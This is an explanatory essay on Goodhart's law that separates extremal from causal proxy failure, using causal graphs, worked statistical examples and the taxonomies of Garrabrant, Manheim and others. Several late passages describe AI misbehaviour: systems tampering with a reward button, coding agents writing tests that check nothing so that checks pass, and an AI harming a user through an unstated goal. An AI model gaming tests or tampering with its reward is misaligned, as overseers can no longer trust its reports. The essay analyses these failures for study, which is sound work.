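# Extremal and causal Goodhart: telling failure at extreme proxy values from failure by acting on a mere correlate

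## Proxies, goals, and the difference between selecting and intervening

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its connection with what it stands for once people optimise it. For example, a head teacher who wants pupils to learn cannot see learning directly, so she looks at test scores. The scores are a fair guide while little depends on them, but once they affect pay or funding, they can rise without pupils learning any more than before.

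In this case, learning is the goal (G) and the test score is the proxy (M, for metric). The goal is what the decision-maker wants, and usually nobody can measure it directly. The proxy is the measure the decision-maker optimises instead. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process favours high proxy values. A basketball coach who signs anyone over six feet applies a little pressure on height, while one who searches the whole country for its tallest person applies much more.

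The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote a paper on monetary policy for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia credits that paper with the first reference to the law. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." The British authorities had adopted a new way of managing money and credit in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the paper, calls the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy". The economist Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularities are real but depend heavily on the institutions of the period that produced the data. Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, in *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, attribute the version most people know, "when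 a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Strathern in 1997.

Neither wording explains why the regularity collapses, which can happen for several reasons. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) is the best-known attempt to separate them. It expands *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a blog post by Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory. Garrabrant counted at least four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy contains noise, so selecting for high proxy values also selects for noise and yields less of the goal than the proxy suggested. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves the proxy into a range where its earlier relation to the goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes on a proxy whose correlation with the goal was not causal, and the goal does not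 change as expected. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends. Manheim and Garrabrant add that the four often occur together and concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

The comments under Garrabrant's post use basketball to illustrate the extremal and causal kinds. Taller people tend to be better at basketball. But the tallest person on record, as the commenter Unnamed pointed out, was Robert Wadlow, who stood 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m) because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. Anyone who extended the trend among ordinary players to his height would have made the extremal mistake of predicting a superb player. To illustrate the causal kind, another commenter imagined a college team of the early 1900s that notices how well tall people play and buys every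 player high-heeled shoes. The players get slower and hurt their feet.

A scout who simply ranked the population by height would find Wadlow at the top of the list without changing anyone's height. The scout's mistake would be to go that far up the list. The team in heels never goes near an extreme, since a six-foot player in three-inch heels measures 6 feet 3 inches, the height that *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives for the best player in the game. The team's mistake is using heels to add the inches.

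The heels example is imperfect because, as the post notes, height does help a basketball player directly, so the correlation is at least partly causal. The post's own example avoids this problem. Someone who wants to be taller observes that height and basketball skill go together, and takes up basketball practice. Skill is the proxy and height is the goal, but practice does nothing for height. Garrabrant admitted that most such examples "sound obnoxious" (another is eating caviar to become rich) and could not think of a good one from AI. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain.

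The scout and the team with the shoes use a proxy in different ways. The scout selects, choosing among existing options by their proxy value without changing how those values arise. The team intervenes by setting the proxy from outside, so that the proxy's usual causes no longer determine its value.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

In ordinary probability notation, P(G | M = m) describes the goal among cases where the proxy happens to equal m, but the notation has no symbol for making the proxy equal m.

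A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from A to B means that A is a direct cause of B. The arrows may not form a loop. Each variable also has an equation that gives it as a function of its direct causes and a random disturbance. *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparative introduction for researchers and graduate students, counts causal graphs among the three major frameworks for causal questions, alongside potential outcomes and structural equation models.

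*Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) defines an intervention as an edit to that list of equations. To work out the effect of do(M = m), we replace the equation for M with M = m and leave every other equation alone. On the graph, this erases the arrows into M and keeps the arrows out of it.

Their example is a garden sprinkler. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the pavement, which makes it slippery. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained. A person who turns the sprinkler on can infer neither, because that person, not the season, determined that it is on. The pavement gets wet either way. Observing something therefore gives evidence about its causes as well as its effects, whereas intervening on it changes only its effects.

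If no chain of arrows leads from M to G, then setting M does not change G, so the distribution of G under do(M = m) is the same as its distribution without the intervention.

### The same proxy value, reached in two ways

Suppose that a pupil's understanding of a subject, X, affects both the pupil's mark on a test, M, and how well the pupil later does in a job that uses the subject, G. The employer cares about G and can see only M. The test itself has no effect on the job, so X is a common cause and there is no arrow between M and G. Put everything on a scale where zero is average:

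X is standard normal (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1)

M = X + A

G = X + B

A and B are noise, such as a lucky guess on the test or a bad manager in the job. Both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent of each other and of X. Manheim and Garrabrant use the same structure, with metric and goal both scattered around a shared X, and note that the two are uncorrelated at any fixed value of X. Among pupils who understand the subject equally well, the mark does not help predict how well they do the job, because it is useful as a proxy only insofar as it is correlated with X.

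Now the employer selects a pupil whose mark is 4. M has variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41, and only about one pupil in 430 scores 4 or more. What should the employer expect of this pupil?

The mark gives X + A = 4. Understanding and luck have the same bell curve and are independent, so nothing in the mark favours one over the other as its source, and on average each accounts for half:

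E[X | M = 4] = 2

The job noise B has nothing to do with the test, so its expected value is still 0. Adding the two parts of G gives:

E[G | M = 4] = 2 + 0 = 2

The usual regression formula gives the same answer. M and G share only X, so their covariance is the variance of X, which is 1. Dividing by the variance of M gives a slope of 1/2, so the predicted value of G when M is 4 is 2.

The employer who took the mark at face value and expected 4 will see a shortfall of 2 points, which is regressional Goodhart. Selection still worked, since the chosen pupil should do far better than the average of 0.

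Next, let someone set the mark to 4 by intervention, for instance a teacher who opens the grade book and types it in for a pupil picked at random. Delete the equation M = X + A and write M = 4. The line for X has not changed, so the pupil's expected understanding is still 0. The equation for G has not changed either:

E[G | do(M = 4)] = E[X] + E[B] = 0 + 0 = 0

Selecting on M = 4 gives an expected G of 2, but setting M to 4 gives 0, even though the grade book shows the same mark in both cases. Setting M to 40 would also give 0.

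The gap between observing a proxy and intervening on it can be wider still. Sargsyan (2026), in *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models*, gives a noiseless example in which a common cause takes the value 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and two other variables copy it. If one copy is the proxy and the other the goal, then the goal is certain to be 1 when we observe that the proxy is 1, but forcing the proxy to 1 leaves the probability that the goal is 1 at p, which is one half for a fair coin. This inequality is a textbook fact about common causes, and Sargsyan's contribution here is a computer-checked proof of it.

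Real interventions are often less drastic than overwriting a number. If the teacher adds 4 points to everybody's mark, the average mark rises to 4 but the average G stays at 0, so the extra points do nothing to improve the goal. They also leave the ranking of pupils unchanged. A pupil who now has an 8 would otherwise have had a 4, and that pupil's expected G is still 2. An employer who knows about the extra points can still use the marks to select pupils, but one who doesn't know will overestimate everybody. The heels are closer to this case than to the typed-in grade, because putting a whole team in identical shoes doesn't change their order of height.

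The employer could not have learned from past records of marks and job performance alone that setting the mark would fail. Consider a second world in which the mark does affect job performance, perhaps because good marks lead to better training. There, M is normal with variance 2, and G = M/2 + C, where C is independent normal noise with variance 1.5. M and G each have variance 2, and their covariance is 1, as before. Because the means, variances and covariance fully determine the distribution of two jointly normal variables, the two worlds produce statistically identical records. Selecting a pupil with M = 4 gives an expected G of 2 in both worlds, but setting M to 4 gives an expected G of 0 in the first, where M and G have a common cause, and 2 in the second. To tell the two worlds apart, the employer needs an experiment or some other knowledge of how marks come about.

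Neither world contains an extremal failure. Under selection, the expected goal is half of M whether M is 4 or 400, because the model uses only linear relationships and normal distributions. Including a case like Wadlow's would require the line relating proxy to goal to bend somewhere beyond the range the records cover. That change doesn't depend on who set M or how, so the two failures look easy to tell apart in the model.

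Extremal and causal failures are sometimes harder to tell apart. Wadlow's disorder gave him far too much growth hormone. Suppose a coach notices that height helps and gives a boy growth hormone until he is almost nine feet tall and can hardly walk. The coach has intervened on the proxy, which suggests a causal failure. But height does help over the ordinary range, and the harm appears only at heights that no team has ever fielded, which suggests an extremal failure. The distinction may matter in practice. If the failure was extremal, the coach should have stopped at seven feet. If it was causal, in the sense of the typed-in grade, no dose would have helped.

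## Extremal failure from selection, causal failure from intervention

Garrabrant's 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy* contains a test that settles the case of the boy on growth hormone, at least on the post's own terms. According to the post, causal Goodhart goes away when one samples a world with a high proxy value without doing anything to raise that value. Here, that means leaving out the coach and finding somebody who grew to almost nine feet unaided. Wadlow did, and he needed braces to walk. The failure still occurs without the intervention, so it is extremal. For the team in heels, the same test removes the failure, because a player who stands 6 feet 3 inches in bare feet is a good signing.

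Garrabrant expects trouble at extreme proxy values because "patterns tend to break at simple joints", and a cutoff at very large M is a very simple joint. Few naturally occurring cases lie above that cutoff, so the goal can be low in all of them while barely changing the correlation in the records.

In causal Goodhart, according to the post, the misleading correlation arises either because the goal causes the proxy or because some third thing causes both. Raising the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal then does not advance the goal. One of Garrabrant's examples, offered with some doubt about whether it fits, is a person who avoids the doctor because not hearing bad news is correlated with being healthy. People who have had no bad news probably are healthier on average, but avoiding the doctor does not make anyone healthier.

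One advantage of the sampling test is that it requires only cases that reached the same proxy value on their own, not knowledge of the causal graph. It also identifies a class of problems in which causal failure cannot arise. Garrabrant's example is choosing between algorithms by how well they do on some test inputs, when the goal is an algorithm that does well on random inputs. Causal failure cannot arise here because the choice does not change how any of the algorithms performs. Regressional Goodhart still applies, so the winner will probably do a little worse on random inputs than on the test inputs, where part of its lead was luck.

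### A correlation that runs into a boundary

*Goodhart Taxonomy* also has a mathematical example of extremal failure in which nobody intervenes on anything. Take a proxy M and a goal G (the post writes U and V) that follow a correlated normal distribution, and throw away every point outside a ball, keeping only those with

M² + G² < n

for some large n. The ball represents a limit on what is feasible, and such a limit has no reason to respect the correlation. Now draw k points and keep the one with the highest M. As k grows, the winner at first gets better on both counts. As k goes to infinity, the winner moves to the far edge of the ball, where M is at its maximum and G is zero. The post puts this end point at a proxy value of n, though its own constraint gives √n. The argument is unaffected.

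Some numbers help. Let both variables have mean 0 and variance 1, let the correlation be 0.8, and let n be 25, so that the ball has radius 5. Without the ball, the expected goal at a given proxy value would be 0.8M, with a standard deviation of 0.6 around that line. The line leaves the ball where

M² + (0.8M)² = 25, which gives M = 5/√1.64 ≈ 3.9

Past that point, the outcomes the line predicts are no longer feasible, and the only cases left have an unusually low G for their M. At M = 4.9, the goal cannot reach 1.

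| Proxy value M | Goal predicted by the line | Expected goal inside the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3.65 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 4.9 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| approaching 5 | 4.0 | 0 |

The expected goal peaks near M = 3.65, slightly before the line reaches the edge, and then falls to zero. This drop would be hard to predict from the records, because the ball removes only about one point in 5,000 and the correlation inside it is still almost exactly 0.8. Someone who searches 1,000 points will typically stop at an M of about 3.2 with a G of about 2.6 and notice no problem. Finding a point beyond M = 4.5 takes more than 100 million draws on average.

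The table also shows a regressional shortfall. At M = 3 the expected goal is 2.4, less than a naive reading of the proxy would suggest, but G still rises with M until M reaches 3.65, after which it falls. Without the ball, this reversal disappears but the regressional shortfall remains, which is how Garrabrant tells the two apart.

The ball and the pupil model from the previous section are together a good reason to treat extremal and causal failure as separate categories. In the pupil model, selecting on the mark works at any value, and typing in a mark fails at any value. In the ball, selecting works at 3 and fails near 5. Each failure can therefore occur without the other. They also need different remedies, since a less greedy search would not help a teacher who types in marks, and a ban on tampering would not help a searcher at the edge of the ball.

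Demski and Garrabrant say that, roughly, regressional failure tends to appear at the lowest levels of optimisation, followed by causal, extremal and then adversarial failure as optimisation increases. The basketball cases fit this order, since adding height with heels failed at three inches, while selecting by height failed only at the very top of the list. Demski and Garrabrant also relate the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolating within a range of data and extrapolating beyond it.

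But the sampling test assumes that nobody has tampered with the marks. Suppose one pupil in 10,000 has a friend with access to the grade book, who types in an 8. Genuine marks of 8 or more occur about eight times in a billion, so an employer who insists on an 8 will meet some 13,000 pupils with a typed-in mark for every genuine one, and the expected G of a new hire is close to zero. An employer who asks for a 3 will hardly notice the problem. The employer only sampled, and sampling fails only at the top, so the failure is extremal by Garrabrant's test. But the top marks stopped predicting G because the friends intervened on them without changing G, so the failure is causal if one looks at the friends' actions rather than the employer's.

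Some later work does not follow Garrabrant's test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised against a learned score, uses the term "causal Goodhart" for a case of pure selection, where causal Goodhart could not occur under that test.

### The subtypes in the 2018 paper

Manheim and Garrabrant restate the post more formally. In their version, a regulator with a goal G and a metric M applies pressure by keeping only the states of a system where M ≥ c. A higher threshold c means more pressure. Regressional and extremal failures are the failures that can occur when the regulator raises c without changing the processes that produce M and G.

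They divide extremal failure into model insufficiency and regime change. In model insufficiency, the regulator has learned a simplified relation that is about right where the data came from and wrong farther out. In symbols, the truth is

G = a + bM + r(M)

and the regulator uses only a + bM, because the remainder r(M) is negligible in the observed range. In regime change, a different process takes over beyond some boundary m*:

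G = f₁(M) when M ≤ m*

G = f₂(M) when M > m*

and the regulator has only ever seen f₁ at work.

Manheim and Garrabrant use wind speed to illustrate both model insufficiency and regime change. In a worked example with invented figures, the operator of an old turbine uses the forecast wind speed M, in metres per second, to choose which days to run it. A day's profit is G = 10M − 0.02M³, because wear increases faster than output. The operator's records all come from days with winds between 5 and 8. In that range the curve stays within 1 unit of a straight line, so the operator uses the line. At a wind speed of 15 the line predicts a profit of about 122, but the true figure is 82.5. At 20 it predicts about 159, but the true figure is 40. These errors are examples of model insufficiency. If the turbine also has a safety brake that stops the blades at 25, it earns nothing above that speed. Even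 the correct cubic formula is useless there, which is an example of regime change.

With enough precise records from calm days, the operator could have detected the slight bend in the curve, but no calm-day record, however precise, shows the effect of the brake. Garrabrant's ball is more like the brake in this respect, because the line 0.8M is almost exact up to M = 3.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's account of causal failure, the regulator acts on the system. They distinguish three subtypes by where it acts, and schools can provide an example of each.

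Shared cause: mark ← understanding → job performance

Intermediary: learning → answers → mark

Metric manipulation: learning → mark, with the action on the mark itself

Suppose that, in the shared-cause graph from the previous section, a school drills its pupils until each has an understanding of exactly 2. The average mark rises to 2, and so does average job performance. But marks now differ only by luck, so their correlation with job performance falls from 0.5 to zero, and an employer can no longer use them to tell who will do well.

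In the intermediary case, someone intervenes on something that lies on the causal path from the goal to the metric. For example, a head teacher wants pupils to learn. What they learn affects the answers they write, and those answers determine their marks. If teachers coach pupils in model answers to the likely questions, marks rise without pupils learning more. In metric manipulation, someone changes the metric directly, such as by typing in a grade.

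The definition of metric manipulation repeats Garrabrant's 2017 definition almost unchanged, and the coached answers fit it well enough. The drilled pupils do not, because their school got more of what it wanted and lost only its means of measuring it.

Manheim and Garrabrant then make an exception, which they call "non-causal effects in causal systems". If a regulator has a mistaken causal graph but only selects, the resulting failure is regressional or extremal, because the paper counts a failure as causal only when the regulator intervenes. An employer who wrongly believes that good marks improve job performance, but uses marks only to choose whom to hire, suffers just the ordinary regressional shortfall. A scout who leaves pituitary disorders out of the causes of height, and then signs the tallest person alive, suffers an extremal failure.

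### A second meaning for "causal"

The meaning of "causal Goodhart" has changed. In 2017 it referred to a correlation without causal backing, where intervening on the proxy doesn't help achieve the goal. Manheim summarised the paper's version, also from 2018, in the post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018). When the causal path between proxy and goal is indirect, he wrote, "intervening can change the relationship between the measure and proxy", and optimising can then have perverse effects. (Manheim presumably meant the relationship between the measure and the goal.) In this version, the original relationship may be genuine, but the regulator's action disturbs it.

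Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of windmills, which change the wind. Suppose a company surveys a plain, correctly finds that more wind means more power, and fills the windiest spot with turbines. Each turbine takes energy out of the air, leaving less for the ones behind it. This is a central case of causal failure under the 2018 definition, but it doesn't count as causal failure under the 2017 definition, because wind does cause power and nobody tried to push up the reading on the wind gauge. The sampling test is inconclusive because the company did choose among existing sites by their proxy value, as the test calls for, but it cannot use a site without building on it.

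The turbine example also involves extremes, since one turbine barely disturbs the wind and a thousand close together disturb it a lot. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that extreme interventions can do worse than moderate ones, but how far one pushes was supposed to distinguish extremal failure from causal failure. A company that has just put up its thousandth turbine has more turbines than any survey covered, and its turbines have changed the wind. This case therefore fits both categories even if we say that the high value itself creates new conditions in extremal failure, while the act of reaching it does so in causal failure.

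A 2026 conference talk, *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, deliberately joins the two questions. Its abstract begins with what sounds like the extremal worry, that a correlation leaves open whether improving a surrogate metric will keep improving the target as optimisation pressure increases. The speaker proposes to answer this with causal models of feedback systems, using the governor James Watt fitted to steam engines as the example.

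### Does causal failure require a mistake?

The two 2018 texts differ on whether causal failure requires a mistake in understanding. In the paper, it does not require the regulator to be uncertain about anything. The company on the plain may know exactly how much its turbines will slow the wind, but the relation it found in its survey will still change. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, however, Manheim writes that causal Goodhart "is always a mistake of understanding".

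Perhaps the paper's claim is about a statistical relation collapsing, while the post's is about a decision turning out badly. A relation can collapse under an action whose effects everybody foresaw, in which case the regulator plans with the new relation. If the action turns out badly by the regulator's own standards, the regulator has usually got something wrong. Goodhart's own sentence was about regularities collapsing, which favours the paper. But a company that foresaw everything and built the right number of turbines has not failed, so it seems odd to include it in a list of failures.

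The post explains in more detail than the paper why causal failures might be more troublesome. Manheim regards regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimisation, which caution helps to prevent. A regulator can limit how far it optimises a fixed metric and check results externally before moving far outside the sample. Caution helps less when the regulator is wrong about the causes, because even a modest, well-meant step can begin the damage.

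Garrabrant suggested using statistical methods to infer the causal structure before intervening. Manheim objects in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that even randomised trials do not reveal the structure well unless one tests every combination of factors. Manheim adds that the inference is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method can do it quickly in every case. When a commenter asked in what sense, Manheim cited a paper and conceded not being an expert in computational complexity. Causal knowledge seems hard to get in practice whether or not the NP-hardness claim holds.

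Manheim also expects these failures to stay hidden until AI systems are in full use, because in tests people have usually limited the system to actions whose effects they understand. He doesn't think it would help to make a system keep its impact small, since the system would estimate that impact with the same faulty causal model.

### What remains as causal failure proper

The post also distinguishes causal Goodhart from mistakes about causal structure that lead to regressional or extremal failure. In causal Goodhart, the regulator's action may change the causal structure itself. The post's example is a regulator who removes birds because they eat crops, overlooking that they also eat other pests. Manheim is alluding to China's mass campaign against sparrows in the late 1950s.

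Killing birds does not change the structure of the causal graph, though. The arrows from birds to insects and from insects to crops were always there, but the regulator had left them out. With those arrows included, setting the number of birds to zero makes the insects multiply. So the example looks like a case of a mistaken graph, which Manheim had just set aside, except that here the regulator acted on the mistake. Garrabrant's original distinction between selecting and acting is the only part of the new dividing line that the example supports.

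A commenter on *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* was confused about the same point. The commenter understood that when people rely on a wrong causal model and tell an AI to optimise something they will regret, Manheim counts the result as regressional or extremal, but was "still a little fuzzy" about what would then count as causal Goodhart. The commenter asked whether it means that people give the AI a sound objective, but the AI changes the world so that its causal model is no longer valid. Manheim answered yes to the first point and partly yes to the second.

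Manheim partly accepts that causal Goodhart can be described as a model leaving its domain of validity as optimisation proceeds. This is a substantial concession, because that description is very nearly the definition of extremal Goodhart.

Manheim gives the example of a person who wants a glass of water and asks an AI for a cup of H2O. The person has never heard of heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the usual one. The AI knows about both kinds of water and supplies them in equal amounts. The harm takes months to appear, so the person's feedback would not catch the error in time.

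It isn't obvious why this is a causal failure in either sense. Nobody raised the proxy by a route that bypassed the goal, as happened with the typed-in grade, and pouring the drink did not change how either kind of water affects the body. It looks more like a relative of extremal failure. The water people normally drink is safe, and a glass that is half heavy water lies far outside that normal range. But the proxy itself is not extreme, since the cup holds an ordinary amount. Manheim remarks that such errors can occur "because of causal connections the humans are unaware of", which is the mistaken graph again. Manheim also remarks that the person should have specified the goal differently, but that would be true of almost any proxy failure.

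Demski and Garrabrant were unsure how to classify AI systems that tamper with whatever their designers have marked as the source of value, such as a reward button. They suggest that this might be extremal Goodhart, because the options with the highest scores tend to be outliers that involve tampering. Or it might be causal, because intervening breaks an empirical correlation between the process that conveys the designers' values and the behaviour they want. They leave open whether it belongs to a fifth type or to none.

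*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critique of Garrabrant's post, offers a general reason for difficulties of this sort. When the categories in a list use different terminologies, it is very hard to show that they don't overlap and that together they cover everything. The critic was thinking mainly of adversarial Goodhart, which is about agents, whereas regressional, extremal "and perhaps causal" Goodhart have statistical definitions. The hesitation over causal Goodhart seems right, because an extreme value describes where the system ends up, an intervention describes how it got there, and a single case can involve both. Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had clarified some of the sub-cases of extremal and causal failure. It did so for extremal failure, but its causal sub-cases introduced the second meaning.

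### Which meaning later writers use

Most later texts use the 2017 definition of causal Goodhart, often while crediting Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 paper. *New paper* (2018), Garrabrant's own announcement of that paper on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was the first. It repeats the 2017 definition and its example of a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. Demski and Garrabrant cite the 2018 paper for the four mechanisms, then describe a proxy that someone raises in vain because the correlation "was not causal in the right way". *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) likewise attributes to Manheim and Garrabrant a category in which the relationship is non-causal and intervening on one variable may fail to affect the other.

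Papers still use the four names. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists them in its review of earlier work, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which concerns coding agents that satisfy a check without doing the work, defines each of them. The second paper uses "causal Goodhart" in the 2017 sense, in which proxy and objective share a common cause that optimising the proxy does not change. It defines extremal Goodhart as beginning at a threshold past which more optimisation makes the true objective worse. A reader who sees "causal Goodhart" cited to the 2018 paper should probably assume the 2017 meaning unless the context shows otherwise.

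People who share a definition may still classify cases differently. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* illustrates regressional Goodhart with an agent told to make code fast. Speed correlates with good engineering under normal effort, but under hard optimisation the agent writes fast code that nobody can maintain. Garrabrant would presumably have called this extremal Goodhart.

The paper's examples of extremal and causal failure are even more alike, because the agents in both could have written the same test file. In the extremal example, an agent maximises test coverage (the share of a program's lines that its tests run) by writing tests that run the lines but check nothing. In the causal example, an agent adds unit tests (small checks on individual parts of a program) that pass without the development effort that normally accompanies them.

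To apply Garrabrant's sampling test, one would need to find out whether the code is good in projects that reached equally high coverage without anyone trying to raise the number. If it is, the agent's failure was causal, whichever heading the example appears under. If the code in those projects is also poor, the failure was extremal.

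## A wrong causal graph versus a wrong function on the right graph

One complaint about Garrabrant's list was that its categories use different terminologies. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (2025), which Mateusz Bagiński wrote based on Justin Shovelain's ideas, addresses this by describing every proxy failure in terms of the decision-maker's causal model. Anyone who knew all the relevant facts about how their actions, the goal and its measurement are connected could in principle work out the best action. Shovelain and Bagiński therefore argue that every proxy failure comes either from ignorance of those facts or from too little computing power to use them.

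They count a case as a failure only if the change in the goal falls short of what the decision-maker expected and the decision-maker, on learning this, sees that a different action would have been better. An employer who hires the pupil with the top mark of 4, expects a 4 and gets a 2 meets only the first condition, because that pupil was still the best choice. The company that foresaw exactly how much its turbines would slow the wind meets neither. Manheim's two texts from 2018 differ on whether causal failure requires a mistake, but under this definition every failure requires one.

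The scheme developed from a 2022 post that sorted proxies by their place in a causal graph. A proxy can cause the goal, as money can cause happiness, or be an effect of it. It can also share a cause with the goal or have no real connection to it. Manheim commented that the post's opening seemed very close to the causal subtypes in the 2018 paper. Shovelain answered that the paper describes how an action can break a relationship between proxy and goal, whereas the post's diagrams describe the relationships.

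### Structure, function and randomness

A decision-maker can get three parts of a causal model wrong: the structure (the variables and the arrows between them), the functions (how each variable depends on its direct causes), and the randomness (the distribution of the noise terms). Shovelain and Bagiński put them in this order because finding the right function for a variable requires knowing its causes.

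The pupil model can illustrate all three errors. In it, the mark is understanding plus luck (M = X + A), and job performance is understanding plus job noise (G = X + B). An employer who thinks the mark itself improves job performance has the structure wrong. An employer who has the right arrows but thinks each point of understanding adds two points of job performance, when it adds one, has a function wrong. An employer who thinks the variance of luck is 1, when it is 9, has the randomness wrong, and will expect a pupil with a mark of 4 to have an understanding of 2 when the right figure is 0.4.

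Shovelain and Bagiński use Alzheimer's disease as their example for structure. Researchers long suspected that plaques of a protein called amyloid beta help cause the disease, and developed drugs against them. If the plaques are only a symptom, removing them may do nothing for the patient. Shovelain and Bagiński's example for randomness is planners who assume that very severe accidents are rarer than they are.

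Their best example of a wrong function is probably animal metabolism. Biologists once expected an animal's resting metabolic rate to rise with the 2/3 power of its mass, because heat escapes through the surface. In the 1930s Max Kleiber found a power closer to 3/4. Both laws have the same causal graph, with an arrow from mass to metabolic rate. If they agree for a small animal, the old law's estimate is about 17% lower than Kleiber's for an animal ten times heavier, and less than half of Kleiber's for one 10,000 times heavier. As in other extremal failures, the error is easy to miss near the data and large far from it.

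Shovelain and Bagiński also ask why the model was wrong when the decision-maker acted on it. In a learning failure, it was wrong from the start. In a transfer failure, it was right at first but out of date by the time of the action. In a non-interference failure, the action itself made it wrong. Each kind of failure can affect any of the three parts, which makes nine combinations. Shovelain and Bagiński define all nine but do not sort their own examples into them, so most of the cases here are only illustrations.

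| | Learning failure | Transfer failure | Non-interference failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Doctors treat a symptom as a cause | An answer key leaks, and marks start to depend on who has seen it | An employer announces a minimum mark, families pay for coaching, and marks start to depend on income |
| Function | A biologist uses the 2/3 law for an elephant | A farmer uses an old fertiliser curve for a new variety of wheat | Doctors prescribe an antibiotic so widely that bacteria become resistant, and the usual dose cures fewer people |
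| Randomness | An insurer underestimates how often huge accidents happen | Engineers design a dam for the last century's floods, and the climate changes | A tax office checks only large discrepancies, and people keep theirs just below the limit |

Shovelain and Bagiński concede that, strictly speaking, an action cannot break the causal structure, because setting a variable does not alter a causal diagram. An action only seems to break it when the strength of some arrow depended on a variable that the diagram left out. In the coaching case, income could always have affected marks, but it made no difference while nobody paid for coaching. This explanation seems right, and it also fits the sparrow campaign.

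### Where Garrabrant's categories go

Shovelain and Bagiński class causal Goodhart as a structural error, for instance when the variable someone acts on does not cause the goal, and extremal Goodhart as a special case of functional error. They treat adversarial Goodhart as a case of the environment differing between learning and acting, which concerns why the model was wrong rather than which part of it was.

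Regressional Goodhart fits their scheme less well, because the scheme treats every decision as an intervention and so has no natural place for selection. They attribute regressional Goodhart to an action that affects the measurement both directly and through the goal. But an employer who picks the pupil with the highest mark does not affect that pupil's mark or luck.

A structural error leads to a causal Goodhart failure only once somebody acts on it, for instance by raising marks, and not while an employer merely selects on marks. So "structural error" is not quite equivalent to "causal Goodhart" in Garrabrant's sense, which requires the action as well as the mistaken belief.

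In return, the scheme easily handles a saturating link, where the proxy affects the goal but the effect flattens or reverses at high values. The coach who gives a boy growth hormone is right that height helps, but he misjudges the height at which it stops helping. The scout makes the same functional error about Wadlow, so the classification doesn't depend on whether the height is natural or came from injections.

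A modest experiment may be enough to find out whether an arrow exists. In the two worlds with identical records, adding one point to the marks of randomly chosen pupils would raise their average job performance by half a point if marks affect performance, and would not change it if marks and performance only share a cause. With enough pupils, the experiment would distinguish the two cases. But it would not show the effect of adding ten points. For that, the employer needs either an experiment with ten points or a reason to believe that the line stays straight.

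Some errors about the function do no harm, because the assumed ranking of actions needs to be right only among the actions the decision-maker will choose from, as a footnote in the post points out. The turbine's true profit curve, 10M − 0.02M³, peaks at a wind speed of about 12.9 metres per second. Below the peak, the operator's straight line overestimates profits on windy days but still ranks any two days correctly. An operator who only wants to run the turbine on the best days therefore makes no bad choices until the options include days with wind speeds above 12.9 metres per second.

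### Knowing the graph is not enough to extrapolate

Statisticians have studied a closely related problem, which is how to predict the results of interventions that differ from anything in the data. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, start from a model that, with M for the proxy and G for the goal, looks like this:

M = h(H, noise)

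G = f(M) + k(H, noise)

H is a hidden common cause, and the causal function f describes how G responds when someone sets M. The aim is to find a rule that predicts G from M with low mean squared error, even under the worst of a given set of interventions.

Suppose we know the graph and also know f exactly at every value of M in the data. This is a strong assumption. Christiansen and colleagues note that it fails in general when there is one predictor, the relations are linear and the noise is normal, as with the employer who has two identical sets of records. If the assumption holds, we can predict well under interventions that keep M within the observed range and meet one further condition. Either at least one of them must cut the tie between M and the hidden cause, as typing in a grade does, or all of them must leave that tie unchanged, as adding four points to everybody's mark does.

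The guarantee does not hold outside the observed range. If f could be any continuous function, then for any prediction rule and any number c, there is a model that fits the data perfectly and under which the rule's worst-case error exceeds the best achievable one by at least c. To see why, suppose the data cover values of M from 0 to 5, and f(M) = M/2 there. Another continuous function equals M/2 up to 5 and then falls by 100 for every further point. At M = 6 the first function gives 3 and the second gives −97.5, but data from the observed range cannot distinguish them. Knowing the causal graph does not help, because it is the same for both functions.

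Restricting the form of f does help. Christiansen and colleagues require that any two candidate functions that agree on the observed range agree everywhere. Straight lines meet this condition, and so do smooth curves that continue in a straight line beyond the data.

A weaker restriction gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose only that the slope of f is never steeper than K, and let δ be the largest distance from an intervention's value of M to the nearest observed value. Two candidates that agree at the edge of the data can each rise or fall by at most Kδ from there, so they differ by at most 2Kδ. If every intervention cuts the tie to the hidden cause, the excess squared error is therefore at most

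(2Kδ)² = 4K²δ²

With K = 2, a prediction can be off by 4 at one unit beyond the data and by 20 at five units, so a small extrapolation may be tolerable even when a large one is not.

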